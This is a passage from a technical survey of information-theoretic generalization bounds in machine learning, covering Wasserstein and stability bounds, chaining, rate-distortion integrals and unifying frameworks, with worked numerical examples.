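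The choice of metric can strongly affect the bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recommend the norm used in the loss for regression and the discrete metric for 0-1 classification. For network weights, they suggest measuring the largest change in any single weight, which keeps the diameter of the weight space small. With a million weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the diameter is 0.2 by this measure and 200 by Euclidean distance. But the smaller diameter does not guarantee a smaller bound, because the Lipschitz constant K can be up to 1,000 times larger under this metric than under Euclidean distance.

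The distance is also hard to estimate. On the real line, sorting two sets of samples gives the exact distance between them, as *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) points out. In m ≥ 3 dimensions, however, the distance between a distribution and a sample of N points from it shrinks only like N^(−1/m), a rate that *Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits* (2026) takes from optimal transport theory. For a model with ten weights, halving this error takes 1,024 times as many samples, and each sample of the algorithm's output requires a complete training run.

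The per-example bound, like its information counterpart, controls only the average gap. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use Markov's inequality to derive a single-draw guarantee from it, but the inequality requires a non-negative quantity, and L(W) − L_S(W) can be negative. The partition algorithm of Harutyunyan and colleagues is again a counterexample to this guarantee, because every distance in the bound is zero.

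### The link to algorithmic stability

An algorithm is stable if changing one training example changes its output only slightly. The subset bound expresses this directly when the subset contains a single example:

|gap| ≤ (K/n) Σⱼ E[Wass(P(W|S), P(W|S without Zⱼ))].

Raginsky, Rakhlin and colleagues had already proved this case in 2016. The second distribution is an average over possible replacements for Zⱼ, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the average distance between the outputs before and after a replacement. So if replacing one example moves a deterministic algorithm's output by at most ε on average, the gap is at most Kε.

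One application is regularized training, where the algorithm minimizes the training risk plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Suppose the loss is convex and K-Lipschitz, and let w and w′ be the minimizers before and after replacing one example. Because of the penalty, each objective is at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² larger at the other's minimizer than at its own. Adding the two inequalities cancels the n − 1 shared examples, and the two remaining examples contribute at most 2K‖w − w′‖/n. So ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2K/(λn), and the generalization gap is at most 2K²/(λn). With K = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.002, even though I(S;W) is infinite whenever the output has a continuous distribution.

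A uniform stability bound can also be derived this way. Let the distance between two models be the largest difference between their losses on any example, which makes every loss 1-Lipschitz. If replacing one training example never changes any loss by more than β, it moves a deterministic algorithm's output by at most β, so the gap is at most β. The Wasserstein bound can be smaller because it averages over training sets instead of taking the worst one.

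The per-example bound can be even smaller. If an algorithm outputs 1 when two fair coin flips agree and 0 otherwise, replacing either flip with a new one changes the output half the time, so the stability bound under the discrete metric is 1/2. The output is independent of each flip, so the per-example bound is zero, which is the true gap under the 0-1 loss. However, calculating the per-example bound requires averaging over the other examples, whose distribution is unknown, whereas an analyst can often prove stability from the training procedure alone.

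## Chaining over successive approximations

Chaining is a method for bounding the largest value of a random process, which is a collection of random variables X_w, one for each index w. Here the index is a model, and X_w = L(w) − L_S(w) is its population risk minus its empirical risk. Like the Wasserstein bounds, chaining uses the fact that similar models have similar losses. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) combines chaining with mutual information to obtain a bound that is finite for some algorithms whose I(S;W) is infinite.

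### Dudley's bound

The process is sub-Gaussian for a distance ρ(w,v) between models if every X_w has mean zero and every difference X_w − X_v is sub-Gaussian with parameter ρ(w,v). For a bounded loss, ρ(w,v) can always be the largest difference between the losses of w and v on any example, divided by √n.

If there are m models and each X_w is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the largest X_w is on average at most σ√(2 log m). This limit is infinite for an infinite class, because it treats all models as unrelated. Two models that lie very close together have almost the same X_w, so the second one hardly raises the maximum. Let N(s) be the smallest number of balls of radius s that cover all the models. In 1967, Richard Dudley proved that

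E[max_w X_w] ≤ 6 Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ √(log N(2⁻ᵏ)),

where k runs over all integers. The terms for very coarse scales vanish, because a single ball covers everything and log 1 = 0.

The proof approximates each model w by a nearby ball centre πₖ(w) at every scale 2⁻ᵏ and writes X_w as the value at one fixed starting model plus the sum of the steps X_{πₖ(w)} − X_{πₖ₋₁(w)}. The starting value has mean zero. The two centres in a step lie within 2⁻ᵏ and 2·2⁻ᵏ of w, so they are at most 3·2⁻ᵏ apart. There are at most N(2⁻ᵏ)² pairs of centres. The largest step at scale k is therefore on average at most 3·2⁻ᵏ√(4 log N(2⁻ᵏ)), which is the term in the sum. Finer scales have more centres, but the logarithm grows slowly while the distance bound halves at each scale.

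### Adding mutual information

Dudley's bound covers the worst model in the class, so it ignores the algorithm. Asadi and colleagues replace the logarithm at each scale with an information term. They divide the models into cells, each of which fits inside a ball of radius 2⁻ᵏ, and they nest the cells so that each one lies within a single cell of the next coarser scale. Let [W]ₖ be the cell that contains the output, or in other words the output rounded at scale 2⁻ᵏ. Because of the nesting, [W]ₖ determines the coarser cell too, and so identifies the whole step. The inequality of Russo and Zou then bounds the average step by 3·2⁻ᵏ√(2 I([W]ₖ;S)), and adding the steps gives

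gap ≤ 3√2 Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ √I([W]ₖ;S).

The sum can start at any k for which 2·2⁻ᵏ is at least the largest distance between two models. The information in the rounded output increases towards I(S;W) as k grows, but the weights 2⁻ᵏ can keep the sum finite even if I(S;W) is infinite. In a bounded space with finitely many dimensions, each halving of the scale adds at most roughly log 2 nats per dimension, so the sum converges.

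Chaining can make the bound worse when the plain mutual information bound is already good. In the one-bit example, the two models are at distance 1, and the rounded output carries log 2 nats at every scale from k = 1 onwards. The chaining bound is therefore 3.53, while the plain bound is 0.589 and the true gap is 0.5.

The information terms help most when an algorithm nearly always picks from a small part of the class. Asadi and colleagues had in mind stochastic gradient descent, which converges to small-norm solutions on linear models. Suppose that at some scale an algorithm can choose among a million cells, but its output falls in the same ten cells 99 per cent of the time. The information at that scale is then at most 2.5 nats, while the logarithm in Dudley's bound is 13.8.

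Asadi and colleagues also bound the average of |L(W) − L_S(W)|, which is not possible with per-example information. This bound adds log 2 to every information term to account for the unknown sign, and it requires a model with zero loss on every example.

### The circle example

Asadi and colleagues' main example is a noisy version of the earlier problem in which the model is a direction in the plane. The algorithm sees one standard Gaussian vector. With probability ε it outputs the vector's exact direction, and otherwise a uniformly random direction. The gap is ε√(π/2), because the random outputs contribute nothing on average. I(S;W) is infinite for every ε above zero.

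At scale 2⁻ᵏ, the partition divides the circle into M = 2ᵏ⁺² equal arcs. The rounded output falls in the same arc as the data vector with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)/M and in each other arc with probability (1 − ε)/M. The information is therefore

I([W]ₖ;S) = p log(Mp) + (1 − p) log(1 − ε).

The table lists the first terms of the sum for an algorithm that always outputs the exact direction (ε = 1) and for one that does so 5 per cent of the time.

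| k | Arcs | Nats, ε = 1 | Term, ε = 1 | Nats, ε = 0.05 | Term, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.693 | 7.06 | 0.0013 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.386 | 5.00 | 0.0036 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.079 | 3.06 | 0.0080 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.773 | 1.77 | 0.0155 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 32 | 3.466 | 0.99 | 0.0274 | 0.088 |
| All finer scales | | | 1.16 | | 0.136 |
| Total | | | 19.04 | | 1.10 |
| True gap | | | 1.25 | | 0.063 |

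Classical chaining with the same partitions gives 19.04 for every ε because it does not depend on the algorithm. The chained information bound shrinks in proportion to ε but remains 15 to 20 times the true gap. Part of this excess can be avoided by starting the sum at k = 0, which is valid because no two points on the circle are more than 2 apart. This lowers the totals to 11.97 and 0.80.

The example shows that chaining can succeed where plain mutual information and classical chaining both fail, but other methods do better on the same problem. The data-side Wasserstein bound from the previous section is at most 1.6ε, or 0.080 at ε = 0.05. For the exact direction, Bu and colleagues point out that the chained information bound is no better than classical chaining. With n examples, the chained bound is 19.04/√n, while their per-example bound is close to the true gap of 1.25/√n.

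### Layers as scales

In *Chaining Meets Chain Rule*, Asadi and Abbe (2019) use the layers of a neural network in place of ever finer cells. They observe that a sequence of rotations can reach any direction on the circle, first by ±90°, then by ±45°, and so on. Each rotation acts like a layer of a linear network. Fixing the first k rotations leaves an arc of possible directions, so the layers reproduce the partitions of the circle.

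For a general network with D layers, the k-th approximation keeps the first k trained layers and replaces the rest with fixed reference matrices. Training must keep the matrix of layer k close to its reference matrix, within a fraction αₖ of that matrix's norm. Replacing layer k then changes the network's output by at most a constant times βₖ = αₖ exp(α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁), and the bound is

gap ≤ (C/√n) Σₖ βₖ √I(S; W₁, …, Wₖ),

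where C depends on the loss, the size of the inputs and the norms of the reference matrices.

Unlike the cells on the circle, the approximations here do not round anything, so the bound is usually infinite unless training is randomized. Its advantage over the plain bound is that it weights the information in each layer by how much that layer can change the output.

Asadi and Abbe then derive a training method that minimizes an upper limit on the population risk. They replace each square root with a linear upper limit and each information term with a relative entropy to a prior. The minimizer is a Gibbs distribution with a separate temperature for each layer. For two layers with temperatures a₁ and a₂ and independent priors Q₁ and Q₂, let V(w₁) be the average of e^{−L_s(w₁,w₂)/a₂} over second layers drawn from Q₂. The method draws the first layer with probability proportional to

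Q₁(w₁) · V(w₁)^{a₂/(a₁+a₂)},

and then draws the second layer from an ordinary Gibbs distribution at temperature a₂. An ordinary Gibbs algorithm would have V(w₁) to the power 1. The smaller exponent makes the first layer more random, because its information appears in both terms of the bound. For deeper networks, the procedure works backwards from the last layer, averaging out one layer at a time and mixing the result with the prior for the remaining layers.

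As a proof of concept, Asadi and Abbe used two nested random searches to train a network with 100 hidden units on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The outer search proposed a new first layer 40,000 times. For each proposal, the inner search took ten steps through second layers to estimate whether to accept it. The temperatures, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, are too low to give a useful guarantee. An ordinary Gibbs algorithm at temperature 10⁻⁶ with MNIST's 60,000 training images would have a fast-rate bound of 33, although the loss never exceeds 2.

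### Conditioning and processing

*Conditioning and Processing* (Hafez-Kolahi, Golgooni and colleagues, 2020) describes two general ways to improve an information bound. Conditioning treats some variable as given, as the CMI bound does with the supersample. Processing replaces a variable with another computed from it, as f-CMI does when it replaces the model with its predictions. Rounding the output at scale 2⁻ᵏ is also processing.

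Chaining the CMI bound removes the logarithm from the rate for VC classes. The unchained bound of Steinke and Zakynthinou has order √(d log n/n) for a class of VC dimension d. Chaining groups models that give similar labels. If two models disagree on a fraction r of the pool, the difference between their terms in the CMI proof is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most 2√(r/n). About (c/r)ᵈ groups, for some constant c, are enough to approximate every model to within a fraction r, and this number does not depend on n. The sum over scales therefore has order √(d/n).

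The numerical gain from chaining is small. For d = 10, the chained bound is about 15.3/√n, using a standard limit on the number of groups and a well-chosen starting scale. The unchained bound is 13.7/√n at n = 10,000 and 16.7/√n at n = 1,000,000, so chaining gives a tighter bound only above about 100,000 examples. The result also holds for any learner that outputs models from the class. In a published review of *Conditioning and Processing* (NeurIPS 2020), one reviewer asked why anyone would use mutual information to prove a bound that holds for the whole class anyway.

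The same reviewer found an error in a theorem stated without nested cells. Each step depends on two approximations, and if the finer one does not determine the coarser one, the pair can contain more information about the data than either does alone. Each can even be independent of the data while the two together reveal part of it, as in the earlier example of whether two coin flips agree. The authors repaired the theorem by assuming a deterministic algorithm, for which the information in the pair is at most the sum of the two separate terms. Two of the reviewers considered this assumption too restrictive.

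### Random approximations

Rounding to cells requires a bounded space, which excludes the Gaussian mean example. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, replace the cells with noisy copies of the output. Each copy Wₖ₋₁ comes from the slightly better copy Wₖ by adding more noise, so it cannot contain information that Wₖ lacks. This does the work of the nesting. If the copies become exact as k grows and their average gap is zero at the coarse end, then

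gap ≤ Σₖ √(E[ρ(Wₖ,Wₖ₋₁)²]) · √(2 I(S;Wₖ)).

For estimating the mean m of a Gaussian with variance v under squared loss, X_w − X_u = 2(w − u)(W − m), where W is the sample mean. Zhou and colleagues add noise of variance v/(2ᵏn) to W, then shrink the result towards m by the factor 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ). The resulting copy Wₖ carries at most ½ log(1 + 2ᵏ) nats about the training set. This limit grows without bound as k increases, but the distances between successive copies shrink fast enough for the chaining sum to converge. The resulting bound on the generalization gap is 13v/n, and the true gap is 2v/n.

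The paper overestimates the length of the steps. Using their exact mean square length gives a bound of 7.8v/n, and reducing the noise variance eightfold instead of twofold at each step lowers the bound to about 5.4v/n. Chaining achieves the fast rate here because it uses only differences between models, just as subtracting the best model's loss does.

With noisy copies, Zhou and colleagues also improve the bound on the circle, from 1.10 to 0.495 at ε = 0.05. Most of the improvement comes from measuring the steps along the circle instead of using the general limit 3·2⁻ᵏ. This change alone lowers the bound to about 0.58. The rest comes from shrinking the noise by a factor of 3.75 per step, which nested cells do not allow because 3.75 is not a whole number. The paper uses the maximum length of each step, although its theorem allows the root mean square. Using the root mean square would reduce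 the bound to 0.29, still more than four times the true gap.

### The rate-distortion integral

Dudley's bound can exceed the average maximum of a Gaussian process by an arbitrarily large factor. In one example, the models w = (w₁, w₂, …) form the ellipsoid Σᵢ wᵢ²/aᵢ² ≤ 1, and the process is X_w = Σᵢ Gᵢwᵢ, where the Gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. The average maximum is within a constant factor of √(Σᵢ aᵢ²). When aᵢ = i^{−β}, lowering β from 0.55 to 0.505 raises this expression from 3.3 to 10.0 and the corresponding sum for Dudley's bound from 29 to 289.

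Liu (2025), in *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting*, replaces the covering numbers with the rate-distortion function, which comes from the theory of lossy compression. For an output with distribution μ, the function r(s) is the smallest mutual information between W and an approximation of W whose root-mean-square distance from it is at most s. Let C(μ) be the largest average of X_W over all selection rules whose output has distribution μ. If the process is sub-Gaussian, then

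C(μ) ≤ 4K ∫ √r(s) ds,

where K is the constant in the integral form of Dudley's bound. The sum above implies that K = 12 suffices.

This improves on Dudley's bound because it uses one output distribution for all scales, while Dudley's bound adds up the worst case at each scale separately. The two bounds differ on the ellipsoid because the distribution that is hardest to approximate changes with the scale.

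The proof uses a construction called lifting, which takes N independent copies of the process and considers strings of N models in which each model appears with the frequency that μ gives it. If μ gives two models a and b probability 1/2 each and N = 4, there are six such strings, including aabb and abab. A string's value is the first copy evaluated at the string's first model, plus the second copy at its second model, and so on. Choosing the best string means matching models to copies with each model's frequency fixed, so the best value per copy tends to C(μ) as N grows.

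The new process is symmetric, because reordering the copies turns any string into any other without changing distances. The logarithm of the number of balls of radius √N·s needed to cover the strings is about N·r(s), apart from a factor of at most 2 in s. Dudley's bound for the strings is therefore proportional to N∫√r(s) ds, and dividing by N gives the result.

For Gaussian processes, the symmetry also gives a lower bound. Xavier Fernique had proved that Dudley's integral is within a constant factor of the true maximum when the process has this symmetry. Liu applies this to the strings and obtains C(μ) ≥ ∫√r(s) ds / K′, with K′ at most 432. The result applies to the Gaussian mean example because X_w − X_v is Gaussian. There the integral is √π·v/n, or about 1.77v/n, and C(μ) is exactly 2v/n. No other rule with the same output distribution has a larger gap than the sample mean.

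A further theorem brings in the algorithm's mutual information. For a finite set of models, it implies

gap ≤ 4K ∫ √min(r(s), I(S;W)) ds.

In the proof, about e^{N·I(S;W)} random strings are enough to imitate the algorithm, so the logarithm of the number of balls, divided by the number of copies N, is at most I(S;W). The bound combines the plain mutual information bound with the rate-distortion integral, and Liu reports that it is sharp up to a constant for Gaussian processes.

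The bound is sharp for the worst selection rule, but not necessarily for each algorithm. An algorithm that ignores its data can have the same output distribution as one that overfits, and the integral is then the same for both. The cap on the integrand helps only if I(S;W) is small. In the circle example, I(S;W) is infinite for every positive ε and the output is always uniform. The capped bound therefore does not shrink as ε falls, whereas the chained information bound does.

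The lower bound also does not hold for all sub-Gaussian processes. For example, the largest of m independent random signs is never more than 1, but the integral for a uniform choice among them grows like √(log m). Liu and Zadik have since adapted the method to Bernoulli processes, which are built from random signs. An internal OpenAI model used a comparison theorem derived from Liu's work as a main ingredient in a short proof of a theorem that characterizes the maximum of such processes.

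Liu applies the integral to estimating an unknown mean that lies in an ellipsoid with aᵢ = i^{−β}, or in the image of one under a map that does not increase distances. The estimator with the lowest training risk has an expected squared error of order n^{−2β/(2β+1)}. As β approaches 1/2, the constant grows like 1/√(2β − 1), whereas using Dudley's integral directly gives 1/(2β − 1). Liu notes that classical methods can also achieve the better constant, but in more steps.

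### Why chaining rarely gives numbers for real models

Researchers have extended chaining to other measures of dependence and to steps between whole probability distributions. Zhang and colleagues extend it to heavy-tailed losses, with tails of the form exp(−x^θ), by using Rényi information and replacing the square root with the power 1/θ. At θ = 1/2, a scale with 1,000 cells contributes (log 1,000)² ≈ 48 instead of √(log 1,000) ≈ 2.6. *Chained Generalisation Bounds* (2022) derives chained versions of several other bounds but finds no general answer to whether chaining makes a bound tighter. Chaining helps most when the algorithm's outputs are highly concentrated.

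Large constants are one obstacle to guaranteeing a trained classifier's performance, because a bound has to be below 1 to be informative. In the Gaussian mean example, Liu's upper bound with K = 12 is 85v/n. The upper and lower bounds together determine C(μ) only to within a factor of about 20,000. Such results still establish how a generalization gap grows or shrinks.

Estimating the information is harder still, because chaining requires it at every scale. For a network with a million weights, each halving of the scale can increase the information by as much as about 693,000 nats. Without a tighter bound on this increase, the chaining sum depends only on the number of cells at each scale, and the result is vacuous for networks with many more weights than training examples. A tighter bound would require estimating the mutual information between a rounded million-dimensional output and the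 whole training set.

A third difficulty is that the general-purpose distance between models uses the largest difference in their losses on any possible example. Under the 0-1 loss, two classifiers that disagree on even one possible input are therefore as far apart as any others, so chaining has no nearby models to use. Measuring disagreement on a supersample avoids this problem, but according to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, the work on this approach lacked concrete examples in which the techniques provably improve on all existing analyses.

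## Frameworks that derive many bounds at once

Most of the bounds so far share a two-step proof, which Hellström and colleagues use to organize their monograph. The first step changes the measure to a distribution under which the model and data are independent, which adds a divergence term to the bound. The second step uses a concentration inequality to limit how much the training risk of a model chosen independently of the data differs from its population risk.

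The families differ in what they put into these steps. Using relative entropy with the whole training set gives the mutual information bound, and replacing the training set with a single example gives the per-example bound. Fixing a pool of examples and measuring the dependence between the model and the selection bits gives a CMI bound, and the second step then concerns sums of random signs. Replacing relative entropy with another f-divergence changes the first inequality, and the second step may then need only a few moments of the loss. Chaining repeats both steps at every scale. Wasserstein bounds fit the recipe less well. Duality handles the change of measure, and the second step is unnecessary because the average gap is exactly zero when the model and training data are independent.

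On this view, mutual information has no special status in learning. Hellström and colleagues contrast this with communication, where mutual information determines the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. In a generalization bound, it appears only because the proof uses a particular change of measure.

The recipe also helps to find which step of a proof fails. In contrastive learning, for example, the loss compares two or more examples at once, so different terms of the training risk share examples and are not independent. As with the duplicated coin flip earlier, only the concentration step fails. In *Towards Generalization beyond Pointwise Learning*, Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) repair this step by working with disjoint groups of examples. If each loss term takes j examples, a training set of n examples splits into only n/j groups, and the mutual information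 bound grows by a factor of √j.

Researchers are still trying different starting points for these derivations. Liu and colleagues and Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025, *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*) both start from the data-processing inequality. With a uniform prior, Guan and colleagues remove the term log(2√n)/n from a standard PAC-Bayesian bound. For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples, no training errors and 95 per cent confidence, this lowers the upper bound on the population risk from 0.0015 to 0.0010.

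A recipe leaves every choice to the analyst. The four frameworks below each turn part of it into a theorem.

### Strongly convex measures of dependence

Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, looked for measures of dependence that guarantee a gap of order 1/√n. The property they identified is strong convexity. Let h(Q) measure how far an output distribution Q lies from the average output distribution P_W, with h(P_W) = 0. The function h is α-strongly convex for a norm if it lies above each of its tangents by at least (α/2)‖Q − Q′‖², where Q′ is the point of contact. Then

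|gap| ≤ √(4HC/(αn)),

where H is the average of h(P(W|S)) over training sets. The constant C is the average squared size of the centred loss ℓ(w,Z) − L(w), viewed as a function of w and measured in the dual norm. The dual norm of a function is the largest change in its average that a unit change in Q can cause.

The second step of the proof comes from online learning, where an algorithm receives examples one at a time. Let F be λ times the difference between the two risks. The potential of F is the largest value of E_P[F] − H(P) over a set of joint distributions P of model and data. This set contains the algorithm's joint distribution, so λ times the gap is at most the value of H at that distribution plus the potential.

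The proof then builds up F by adding the training examples one by one. Each addition changes the potential by a first-order term and a curvature term. The first-order term is an average under a distribution that was optimal for the earlier examples. Lugosi and Neu show that the model in this distribution can be taken to be one trained on those earlier examples and on fresh ones, so it is independent of the new example and the first-order term is zero. Strong convexity limits each curvature term to λ²C/(αn²). The n curvature terms therefore add up to at most λ²C/(αn), and choosing the best λ gives the theorem.

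For relative entropy, α is 1 and the bound becomes √(4C·I(S;W)/n), where C is the second moment of the largest centred loss over all models. In the one-bit example C = 1/4, so the bound is 0.833, which is looser than the 0.589 from the original argument, but it requires the loss to have only a finite second moment. The bound is consistent with the earlier heavy-tailed example, in which the bias grew while the information stayed small, because the second moment of the largest of N independent estimates grows with N, and so the bound grows too.

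Lugosi and Neu can also recover the original mutual information bound with its exact constant by enlarging the set of distributions in the potential until the Donsker–Varadhan formula applies. They acknowledge that this amounts to rewriting Xu and Raginsky's proof.

For chi-squared, the theorem gives √(4Cχ²/n), where C is now the variance of the loss averaged over models. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly gives √(Cχ²/n), which is half as large. In the one-bit example, the two bounds are 1 and 1/2. A variant of the argument covers losses with infinite variance and gives a bound with the same slow rate as the V_α bounds.

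A less familiar choice of h is the relative entropy after adding Gaussian noise to both output distributions. The noise is used only in the analysis. This smoothed entropy is at most the squared Wasserstein distance of order two, divided by twice the noise variance, so it can stay finite when I(S;W) is infinite. If every derivative of the loss in w is at most β, the bound in d dimensions has order β√(d·E[Wass₂²]/n). The √β printed in the paper in place of β must be a mistake, because doubling the loss doubles both β and the gap. Unlike the first Wasserstein bounds, this one always shrinks with n when the outputs stay in a bounded region. But the smoothness condition is strict and excludes even the absolute loss.

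The paper also states a per-example version without proof. At n = 1 it should agree with the main theorem, but it lacks the theorem's factor of 4 and would limit the one-bit gap to 0.416, below its true value of 0.5. High-probability guarantees and fast rates remain open in this framework. Lugosi and Neu found no general way to show which f-divergences are strongly convex, so each new one needs its own proof.

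### Decorrelation, couplings and chaining

Chu and Raginsky, in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023), change the first step so that it also works for chaining. Their decorrelation lemma concerns two distributions P and Q with probability ratio r = P/Q, and two non-negative functions f and g. For Gaussian-type tails it reads

E_P[fg] ≤ √2 · E_P[f√log(1 + r)] + E_Q[f(e^{g²} − 1)].

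The proof uses the inequality xy ≤ √2·x√log(1 + x) + e^{y²} − 1 for non-negative x and y. If y is at most √2·√log(1 + x), the first term on the right is at least xy. Otherwise, x is less than e^{y²/2} − 1. Since y is less than e^{y²/2} + 1, the product xy is less than (e^{y²/2} − 1)(e^{y²/2} + 1) = e^{y²} − 1. Setting x = r and y = g, multiplying by f and averaging under Q gives the lemma.

To obtain a mutual information bound, let f be the constant σ√(6/n) and let g be |L(w) − L_S(w)| divided by f. Under independence, the sub-Gaussian condition keeps the average of e^{g²} − 1 at or below 1. The average of √log(1 + r) is at most √(I(S;W) + 1). After some rounding up, the result is

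E|L(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √(24σ²(I(S;W) + 4)/n).

The original bound on the generalization gap is √(2σ²I(S;W)/n). For a loss in [0,1], with I(S;W) = 10 nats and n = 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.022 and the other is 0.092.

Chu and Raginsky attribute the additional term of order 1/√n to the absolute value inside the average. Even a model fixed in advance has a training risk that fluctuates by about σ/√n, and absolute differences do not cancel. The absolute value explains only a small part of the increase. Allowing for the unknown sign adds at most log 2 nats, as in the chaining bounds, so the original argument also bounds the average absolute difference by √(2σ²(I(S;W) + log 2)/n), which is 0.023 in the same example. The rest of the increase comes from the constants in the lemma and the rounding.

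To derive the CMI bound in the same way, we fix the pool and let P and Q be the output distributions with and without conditioning on the selection bits. The concentration then comes from random signs. For a loss in [0,1], the bound is √(24(CMI + 4)/n), which is vacuous for every algorithm when n is 96 or less.

Both bounds stay positive even for an algorithm that ignores its data, whose average gap is zero. Couplings fix this by comparing the trained model with a model V drawn independently of the data. V has an average gap of zero, so only the change from V to the trained model matters. The analyst draws the two models jointly, applies the lemma to the pair, and chooses f to reflect the size of the difference between their losses. If the algorithm ignores its data, the two models can be identical, so the bound is zero.

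Chaining divides this change into smaller ones. The analyst inserts a sequence of intermediate distributions between the independent model and the trained model, couples each with its neighbour and applies the lemma to every step. Because f multiplies both terms of the lemma, it can represent a random step length. Using noisy copies Wₖ as the intermediate models recovers the stochastic chaining bound, except that √I(S;Wₖ) becomes √I(S;Wₖ) + 2 at every scale and the constants grow. For the Gaussian mean and the copies used earlier, the bound rises from 7.8v/n to about 48v/n, which keeps the fast rate.

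The intermediate distributions can also lie along the shortest path, in Wasserstein distance, between P(W|S) and P_W. The resulting bound requires no Lipschitz condition on each individual loss, but it contains relative entropies as well as distances. The relative entropies are infinite for the Gaussian sample mean, because each point on the path is a weighted average of the trained model and an independent one, with known weights, so two neighbouring points determine the trained model. The bound therefore cannot replace the Wasserstein bounds derived from duality.

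Chu and Raginsky also derive high-probability guarantees, and the constants matter here too. For an algorithm that picks each of 1,000 models equally often, their single-draw bound requires roughly 14,000 examples to keep the two risks within 0.05 of each other at 99 per cent confidence, compared with 2,400 for the maximal leakage bound. The framework is more useful for proving how a quantity grows than for calculating sample sizes. For instance, it yields Xavier Fernique and Michel Talagrand's upper bound on the average maximum of a random process. Chu and Raginsky leave for future work processes with a mixture of Gaussian and exponential tails, and any connection with the approach of Lugosi and Neu.

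### Choosing n training examples from n + m

The pools in CMI bounds contain either n unused examples or just one. Lu and colleagues allow any number m. They divide a pool of n + m examples into k equal blocks and, in each block, pick n/k examples at random for training. The variable Uᵢ records the choice in block i. For a loss in [0,1],

gap ≤ (1/k) Σᵢ √(c · I(W;Uᵢ|block i)),

where c depends only on n, m and k. Particular choices give bounds from earlier sections:

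| Unused examples m | Blocks k | Factor c | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (n + 1)²/(2n²) | Leave-one-out CMI |
| n | n | 2 | One selection bit, given its pair |
| m → ∞ | 1 | 1/(2n) | Mutual information |
| m → ∞ | n | 1/2 | Information per training example |

The original CMI bound, which conditions on all n pairs, is not a special case but follows from the second row.

CMI is smaller than I(S;W) by the information that the output carries about the pool as a whole. As m grows, the training examples become a tiny fraction of the pool and this difference vanishes, so CMI approaches I(S;W). Lu and colleagues prove this for a finite set of models. In the one-bit example, the bound falls from 0.833 at m = 1 to 0.733 at m = 2, 0.629 at m = 9 and 0.589 in the limit.

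In other problems, an intermediate m gives a tighter bound than either extreme. For the mean of 100 Gaussian draws, with a general loss in [0,1] and one unused example per block (so k = m), m = 1 gives the earlier leave-one-out bound of 1.53. As m grows, the mean carries less information about the choice in each block, but the factor c increases. The bound falls to 0.071 at m = 2 and about 0.055 at m = 10, then rises to 0.062 at m = 50 and 0.071 at m = 100. All of these values exceed the bound of 0.050 obtained from the information per training example.

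Lu and colleagues report a problem in which an intermediate value also improves on that bound. The data are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the squared loss is capped at 1. The algorithm chooses between the models −1 and 1 according to the sign of the sample mean. With m = 2 and two blocks, their bound is lower than the leave-one-out, pairwise and per-example bounds. The problem is easy, since the algorithm picks the wrong model with probability 0.002 at n = 2 and less often for larger n.

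They also find an advantage at m = n/2 for the Gaussian mean with uncapped squared loss when they use exact exponential averages instead of the factor c, but it disappears for large n. A larger block increases the information but reduces the variance of the difference between training and test losses by the same factor, so the bounds for blocks of any fixed size, for pairs and for single examples all approach v√(2/n). The choice of m therefore changes constants here but does not produce a fast rate.

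For the average of n coin flips, small m is a poor choice. Anyone who knows the pool of n + 1 flips can tell from the average whether the missing flip was heads or tails. With a 40 per cent chance of heads, the leave-one-out bound tends to 0.58 as n grows, although the true gap is 0.48/n. The bounds of Lu and colleagues keep falling as m increases, so the mutual information limits are the tightest in the family for this problem.

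The same construction works with losses in place of models. For the 0-1 loss and an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, Lu and colleagues extend the exact Jensen–Shannon identity from m = n to every m, with weights n/(n + m) and m/(n + m) on the two risks. The two risks are the same for every m, so an analyst can use whichever m makes the information easiest to compute.

### Compression at a variable rate

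The fourth framework replaces the output with a simpler one before measuring information. Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, imagine N independent runs of an algorithm and a fixed list of strings of N models. Each run has a rate R(S,W). The algorithm is compressible at these rates if, among the first e^{ΣR} strings on the list, there is almost always one whose average squared difference between the two risks is within ε of that of the actual outputs. The probability of finding no such string must fall at least as fast as δ^N. For a σ-sub-Gaussian loss it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

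L(W) − L_S(W) ≤ √(4σ²(R(S,W) + log(√(2n)/δ))/(2n − 1) + ε).

An earlier version of the framework used the same rate for all runs, so its bounds depended on the unknown data distribution. With a variable rate, the bound can depend on the training set instead. For a prior Q, setting the rate to log(P(W|S)/Q(W)) and ε to 0 gives a single-draw version of a PAC-Bayesian bound. For the choice among 1,000 models, this bound requires about 3,200 examples for an accuracy of 0.05 at 99 per cent confidence, compared with 2,400 for maximal leakage and 14,000 for decorrelation.

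The most general theorem in the paper applies to any function of the training set S and the output W, and its proof does not depend on lists of strings. Suppose a proposed limit on the function fails with probability q. The distribution of S and W conditioned on failure has relative entropy log(1/q) with respect to their joint distribution. The function exceeds the limit in every failing run, but a change of measure gives an upper bound on its average over those runs that depends on log(1/q). If this upper bound is below the limit for every q above δ, there is a contradiction for each such q, so the limit fails with probability at most δ.

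A companion theorem covers averages. Let Ŵ be a compressed version of the output, and let ε be the most by which the gap of W exceeds that of Ŵ. Then

gap ≤ √(2σ²I(S;Ŵ)/n) + ε.

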